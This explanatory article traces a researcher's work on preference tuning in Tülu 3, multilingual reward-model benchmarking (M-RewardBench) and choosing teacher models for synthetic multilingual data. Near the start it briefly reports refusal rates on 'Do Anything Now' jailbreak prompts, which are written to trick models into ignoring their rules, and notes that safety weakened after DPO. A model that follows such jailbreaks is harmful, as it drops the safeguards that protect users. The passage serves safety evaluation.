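| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 26.3 | 49.6 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 94.4 | 89.0 |

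Reinforcement learning then added only 0.4 points to the average at 8B and nothing at 70B. DPO also raised the average on tests that the team had set aside during development, by 2.0 points at 8B and 3.4 at 70B. The big rise on AlpacaEval 2 is harder to interpret, because a language model scores that test and may share some of GPT-4o's preferences.

Safety got worse after DPO, most of all on "Do Anything Now" prompts, which are written to trick a model into ignoring its rules. The 70B model refused 93.7% of them after SFT and 69.0% after DPO. Part of the reason may be that safety was not among the four qualities GPT-4o rated. Even so, the finished model's safety average was 88.3%, well above the 76.5% of Meta's own assistant version of Llama 3.1 70B.

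Across all the tests, the finished Tülu 3 models averaged 65.1 at 8B and 76.2 at 70B. Meta's versions, trained from the same base models, averaged 62.9 and 74.1. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 66.5, higher than the 8B Tülu model. All of these models date from 2024, and newer ones have since overtaken them.

### Human and model annotators

The team also ran its own pipeline on the prompts from three existing datasets: UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, which Miranda had helped to create. In each case, models trained on the new version did better than those trained on the original.

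The pipeline replaced the responses as well as the labels, so the improvements to HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, which had human labels, do not show that GPT-4o is a better judge than people. The new responses came from a more recent pool of models and may simply have been better examples to learn from. UltraFeedback also improved, even though its original labels already came from a language model. A fair test would keep the responses the same and change only the labels.

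Miranda addressed the choice between human and model annotators more directly in *Hybrid Preferences*, the first project he co-led at Ai2, with Yizhong Wang. He says it examines human factors in annotation and how to collect good data efficiently. Its method, also called HyPER, learns which preference items to send to a person and which to a language model.

MultiPref came out of the same project. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) later used it in *ResponseRank* to study the strength of preferences. The usual reward-model loss treats a narrow win and a clear one alike, since the label records only which response won. ResponseRank uses agreement between annotators, which a dataset with a single label per pair cannot provide, as a sign of how strong a preference is. If everyone prefers the same response, the difference is probably larger than if the annotators are split, and the reward model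 learns to leave a wider gap between the scores. Kaufmann and colleagues caution that such signs are noisy, so their method uses only the order of the comparisons within similar groups.

### Miranda's part in the team projects

Miranda is one of seven core contributors among Tülu 3's 23 authors. The paper credits him, Faeze Brahman, Shengyi Huang, Hamish Ivison, Nathan Lambert, Valentina Pyatkin and Chris Wilhelm with developing the preference-tuned models, which included training them and preparing the data. It does not list him among those who worked on the SFT or reinforcement learning models. The credits are not broken down by experiment, so the findings on prompts, judges and training methods belong to the group. The extra preference data that Miranda counts as his main contribution to Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 came from the on-policy pipeline.

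He worked with many of the same people throughout his time at the institute. Pyatkin, Noah A. Smith and Hannaneh Hajishirzi co-authored RewardBench, Tülu 3 and *Hybrid Preferences* with him. Brahman, Wang and Pradeep Dasigi worked on Tülu 3 and *Hybrid Preferences*.

Tülu 3 started from a Meta model, whereas OLMo is Ai2's own family of language models. Miranda's examples for OLMo 3 cover tool use, which the Tülu 3 team had left for future work. In tool use, a model calls another program, such as a search engine, and uses the result in its answer.

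*Consent in Crisis* (2024), which Miranda co-wrote with many others, audits the restrictions websites place on using their content to train AI.

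## Reward models and synthetic data in many languages

RewardBench, the test Miranda helped build at Ai2, is in English. Developers also use reward models to train assistants that answer in Arabic or Indonesian, and a model that ranks English responses well may do worse in those languages. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) measured the drop in performance.

Srishti Gureja and Miranda were the paper's lead authors and contributed equally. Gureja, Sara Hooker and Marzieh Fadaee worked at Cohere Labs, the research arm of the Canadian AI company Cohere, and several co-authors came from its open research community. Nathan Lambert was the only author from Ai2 besides Miranda. The paper appeared at the Association for Computational Linguistics meeting in Vienna in July 2025.

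### Making the benchmark

The team translated RewardBench's prompts and responses with Google Translate, then had people check the results. They removed prompts with several translation errors and prompts that make sense only in English, such as a request for two words that rhyme with "moon". They also removed some programming tasks because machine translation handled them badly. This left 2,869 of the 2,985 triples. Five of the removed triples came from Safety and Reasoning, and the rest came from the two chat sections.

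The questions are the same in every language, so scores can be compared directly across languages. The paper counts 23 languages, apparently counting Chinese twice, in simplified and traditional characters, and its results table has 22 columns.

A new section tests whether a reward model can recognize a good translation between English and German or Chinese. The team used texts that each had five translations, rated by people from 1 to 6. Easy pairs match the highest-rated translation with the lowest, and hard pairs match two of the other three whose ratings were close but at least half a point apart. There are 800 pairs in all.

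To check that the original labels still held after translation, the team asked native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish to choose between the responses in a sample of items. Their choices initially matched the labels 80% to 87% of the time. They had often preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal, and the team discussed these cases with them before settling the labels. Agreement after this refinement was 94% to 98%, but those discussions made it a less independent check.

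### Three kinds of reward model

The full results cover 23 reward models of three kinds:

- A classifier reward model gives each response a score. Developers train it on preference pairs with the loss explained earlier. The team tested four.
- A generative reward model is an ordinary language model that acts as a judge. It receives both responses in a prompt and writes a short explanation and a verdict. The team tested 14.
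- An implicit reward model is a language model trained with DPO, which the team compared with its frozen copy to get scores, as in RewardBench. The team tested five.

On average, generative models scored about 3% lower in other languages than in English. Classifier and implicit models both scored over 8% lower, and the worst model of each type scored more than 13% lower.

GPT-4 Turbo, a generative model, had the highest average score at 83.5% and varied little across languages, from 81.9% in Persian to 85.2% in French. URM Llama 3.1 8B, the best classifier, averaged 76.2% and varied more, from 64.0% in Hebrew to 79.8% in Spanish.

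Even so, a developer with a small model may not want to use it as a judge. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, from the same model family as URM, averaged only 63.8% when tested as a generative model. It matched URM in Hebrew, with 64.1%, but trailed it by almost 14 points in Spanish. URM, a classifier, varied more across languages because it scored much higher in most of them.

The drop also varied by type of question. The table gives the average drop in points for the ten best models, seven of which were generative.

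| Section | All ten | Seven generative models | Three others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 6.2 | 1.7 | 17.1 |
| Chat Hard | 5.6 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Safety | 6.0 | 4.4 | 8.9 |
| Reasoning | 2.3 | 1.6 | 3.4 |

The first column contains the published averages. The other two are averages of the published figures for each model, which don't quite reproduce the first column. Most of the generative models' advantage came from ordinary chat. On Chat Hard, where the wrong answer looks plausible, they lost slightly more than the others.

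### The same question in two languages

A reward model can be equally accurate in two languages and still rank some pairs differently. Suppose it ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly in English and 80 of the same 100 in Indonesian. The 20 errors may fall on the same pairs in both languages, or on entirely different pairs, in which case its rankings differ on 40 of the 100.

Gureja and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to compare a model's choices in English with its choices in another language. Miranda had earlier used the same measure to compare human annotators. If two sets of choices would match half the time by chance, full agreement gives a kappa of 1, and 60% agreement gives (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2.

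No model reached 1, and the most accurate models were not always the most consistent. Gemma 2 9B averaged 76.6% accuracy and Llama 3 70B 71.8%, but the Llama model agreed with its own English choices more often. Most disagreements were in the Chat section, where the better answer is often a matter of taste, with fewer in Safety and Reasoning.

### What a translated test can miss

Some of the drop from English may be due to the translations. When the team replaced Google's translations with those of a weaker system, NLLB 3.3B, scores fell by one to three points. They did not try human translations, which might have raised scores.

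Translation also carries over the original test's assumptions. People wrote the prompts in English, and the labels for the better answers come from the English version. A reward model can therefore score well without knowing what counts as polite in Japanese or what advice an Indonesian reader would find strange. Gureja and colleagues found cases where a native speaker preferred the response that the English label rejects, and left a test of cultural preferences to future work. They also did not show that a high score leads to better multilingual assistants.

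The results table does not include Filipino. Indonesian is the only language in it that belongs to the same family, Austronesian, and its scores were mostly above average. That is weak evidence about Filipino, because a model's ability in a language depends heavily on how much text in that language it was trained on. Averaged over all 23 models, scores ranged from about 64% in Persian to about 70% in Portuguese.

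### Later tests

In *CroCo* (2026), the newer reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and the newer judge Qwen3.6-35B-A3B outperformed the models in the original paper.

*Lost in Translation* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found similar unevenness across languages when it tested 22 models that judge responses about images and charts, in 25 languages. Accuracy varied substantially between languages even for the best judges, and a model's size was a poor predictor of its performance across them. But this benchmark also extends an English one by translation, so it has some of the same limitations.

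*MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a response reads as if a native speaker had written it, which M-RewardBench does not cover. Sebastian Ruder had also worked on M-RewardBench. Across 47 languages, language models judged responses better when comparing two than when scoring one alone, but still did worse than human annotators.

M-RewardBench only tests which of two responses a reward model scores higher, but developers often use the score itself, for example to block every response below a cutoff. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reward models and judges on the same content in 23 languages and found that they gave it higher scores in languages with less text online. The paper came from Miranda's laboratory at Cambridge, but he did not co-write it.

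The reward model Skywork-LLaMA-8B ranked 93% of safety pairs correctly in English and 87% in Ukrainian, but with a single cutoff for all languages, 23% of the English responses passed and 67% of the Ukrainian ones did. In one pair, the worse response accepted the premise of a loaded question about free speech and hate speech. It scored −4.51 in English, below the cutoff, and +3.57 in Ukrainian, above it.

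The training loss partly explains the pattern in classifiers, since nothing in it keeps scores at the same level across languages. But judges trained without that loss showed the same pattern, with shifts of about half a point on a five-point scale, so other causes must contribute. Translation quality may account for some of the shift, because M-RewardBench's translations came from Google Translate, although Zhou and colleagues describe them as professional human work.

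### Choosing a teacher

At Cambridge, Miranda moved from testing models that judge responses to testing models that write them. Developers often train a small "student" model on synthetic data, which are examples written by another model, the "teacher". They tend to pick the largest teacher, even though it may be weak in the language they need. In *Polyglot Teachers*, Miranda and colleagues asked how developers could choose a better teacher.

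The team compared ten teachers in Arabic, Czech, German, Spanish, Indonesian and Japanese. Each teacher wrote 10,500 examples per language, in equal parts by three methods:

- Generate: the teacher sees a few sample prompts with responses, then writes a new prompt and a response to it.
- Translate: the teacher translates an English prompt into the target language and answers it there.
- Respond: the teacher answers an existing prompt in the target language.

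The team ran this three times with different random seeds and finetuned a student model on each set of examples. In the main experiment, every student started as Ai2's OLMo 3 7B. Including the follow-up experiments, the project generated over 1.4 million examples and trained 240 students.

### The Polyglot Score

Half of each teacher's score is for data quality, which combines four measures: how varied the prompts are, how varied the responses are, how fluent the responses are, and how highly a multilingual judge rates them.

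The team measured fluency by perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text, so lower is better. Gemma 3 27B's Arabic responses had an average perplexity of 4.4, while Llama 3.1 8B's had about 62,000, which suggests that some of Llama's responses were garbled. To combine all four measures, the team converted each result to the number of standard deviations above or below the mean, then averaged them.

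The student-performance half uses three tests: general and cultural knowledge, school mathematics, and M-RewardBench, where the student has to pick the better response. For each test, the team calculated the "performance gap recovered":

(student − base) / (reference − base)

The base is the model before finetuning, and the reference is a version finetuned by the model's own developers. If the base scores 40, the reference 60 and the student 55, the result is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.75, which means the student has closed three quarters of the gap between the base and the reference. A result above 1 means the student scores higher than the reference, and a negative result means finetuning made the student worse than the base.

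This measure becomes unstable when the base and the reference are close. With a base of 40 and a reference of 42, a student at 45 would get 2.5. Something similar may have happened in German, where the average for each teacher's students was between 1.8 and 3.1. In Czech, seven of the ten teachers got the same result, 0.538, so the Czech ranking depends almost entirely on data quality.

The Polyglot Score adds the two halves and rescales the sum. Zero is meant to be average, although nine of the ten teachers scored above zero.

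| Teacher | Parameters (billions) | Average Polyglot Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 | 0.726 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 32 | 0.706 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 | 0.595 |
| Command A | 104 | 0.546 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 | 0.469 |
| GPT-4o mini | undisclosed | 0.461 |
| IBM Granite 4.0 | 3 | 0.312 |
| IBM Granite Micro | 0.4 | 0.304 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 0.140 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | −0.356 |

The teachers' scores differed widely between languages. Every teacher scored well in German, but only Gemma 3 27B scored above zero in Arabic. Scores were generally higher in languages with more text on the web.

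The team repeated the comparison in three languages with student models from other families. Gemma 3 27B stayed in the top three for all four student models. Aya Expanse 32B was in the top three for two of them and fourth for the other two.

### Does size matter?

Llama 3.1 70B came ninth, behind a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters. To test whether a model's size predicts how good a teacher it is, the team fitted a regression of the Polyglot Score on the logarithm of the number of parameters. They had to leave out GPT-4o mini, and used 27 data points from three runs of each of the other nine teachers. The estimated effect was 0.053, with a standard error of 0.080. The p-value was 0.507, which means that if size made no difference, chance would produce a link at least this strong about half the time.

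That result leaves open whether teacher size has an effect, because only nine teachers were tested. Repeating a run makes each teacher's score more reliable but doesn't add teachers. A rough 95% range for the effect is −0.10 to 0.21. If the logarithm is natural, a teacher ten times larger could score anywhere from 0.24 lower to 0.48 higher. The top of that range is almost twice the score gap between the largest and smallest Gemma teachers.

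The effect of a teacher's size is also hard to separate from that of its model family. Within the Gemma, Llama and Granite families, the larger teacher always scored higher, though the difference was tiny for Granite. The results do show that a small model from a family that is strong in the target language can be a better teacher than a large model from a weaker family, but they don't settle whether a developer should choose the larger of two models from the same family.

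Data quality was more informative. The team combined the measures into a few factors and used them to predict how well the students would do. On the held-out fifth of the data, the predictions had an R² of 0.664, so they explained about two thirds of the variation in student performance. Predictions for a new teacher may be less accurate, because the 180 data points were three runs each of 60 combinations of teacher and language, and a random split could put runs of the same combination in both the held-out data and the rest.

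### The recipe

Miranda and colleagues turned these results into practical advice:

1. Have several candidate teachers write samples, and compare the quality of the samples. This is cheaper than training a student for each teacher.
2. If that isn't possible, use a teacher from the student's own model family, provided it is good at the language. Such a teacher came first or second for three of the four student models. Llama was the exception.
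3. For a language with plenty of good data, such as German, let the teacher write new prompts. For languages with less, such as Arabic and Indonesian, have it answer existing prompts or translate English ones.
4. Start with about 10,000 examples per language, since the benefit of adding more diminished after that.

The third point is the least settled. In Indonesian, Gemma 3 27B did about as well when writing new prompts (1.189) as when translating them (1.196), but did far worse when answering existing ones (0.046). For Aya Expanse 32B, answering existing prompts worked best, so a developer would have to try the methods with their chosen teacher model.

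The team got better results when the teacher translated the prompts than when NLLB did. They used a small version of NLLB with 600 million parameters, so a stronger translation system might have closed the gap. For languages with very little data, they recommend collecting some from people as well.

### The Tagalog test

The team then tried the recipe on Tagalog, which had not been used for the Polyglot Score. They finetuned the 4-billion-parameter base version of Gemma 3 on different sets of examples and tested the resulting models on FilBench, Miranda's benchmark for Philippine languages.

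| Training examples | FilBench score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 from public Tagalog datasets | 47.24 | |
| 10,000 from GPT-4o mini | 47.67 | 0.43 |
| 10,000 from Gemma 3 27B | 49.52 | 1.85 |
| 25,000 from Gemma 3 27B | 49.73 | 0.21 |

Between the second and third rows, the team also tried Aya Expanse 32B, which has a higher Polyglot Score than GPT-4o mini and improved results slightly. Most of the 1.85 points came with the switch to Gemma. The team attributes this gain to the shared model family, but Gemma 3 also covers more than 100 languages, compared with 23 for Aya Expanse, so it may have written better Tagalog.

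The public datasets did almost as well as GPT-4o mini's examples. Synthetic data from a poorly chosen teacher was therefore little better than free public data, although some of the public data was also partly synthetic.

The best 4B student scored higher than Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is twice its size and scored 47.38. The 12B and 27B students did better still, but scored below Google's own finetuned versions of the same models, which reached 54.04 and 55.17 after much more elaborate post-training. GPT-4o, the benchmark's leader, scored far higher than all of them.

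In 2024, Miranda called for at least 100,000 supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples in Philippine languages. In this test, increasing the set from 10,000 to 25,000 examples added only 0.21 points, while using a better teacher model added much more. The test can't show whether a larger human-written set would help.

The team released the paper in April 2026. In a later revision, they thanked reviewers from the May round of ACL Rolling Review, a peer-review service that language-processing conferences share. Neither the revised version nor its entry in Cambridge's repository lists a conference or journal.

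### Models for cheap phones

*Multilinguality at the Edge* (2026), a second Cambridge paper from the same month, explains why small student models matter. It surveys 232 papers on models that cover many languages, models that run on modest hardware, or both. Miranda wrote it with Songbo Hu and Korhonen at Cambridge and Roi Reichart at the Technion in Israel.

Countries with many languages often have poor internet access, so people there can't rely on a model in a distant data center. Of the 21 countries with more than 100 living languages, 12 have low or lower-middle incomes. A model running on the phone would avoid this problem, but a phone typically has 6 to 12 gigabytes of memory, and a model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each needs about 14 gigabytes.

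The two goals conflict because larger models generally handle many languages better, and compressing a model tends to make it worse at its weaker languages. Some languages also take more energy to process because the software splits their words into more pieces. Researchers have mostly worked on one goal at a time. Of the 29 papers in the survey that cover a single language, 25 are only about running models on small devices.

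To keep the number of papers manageable, the survey team required at least 100 citations for work from 2021 and at least three for work from 2025. Papers on less-studied languages tend to be cited less, so this rule may have affected the findings by excluding some of the local projects that the survey is meant to help.
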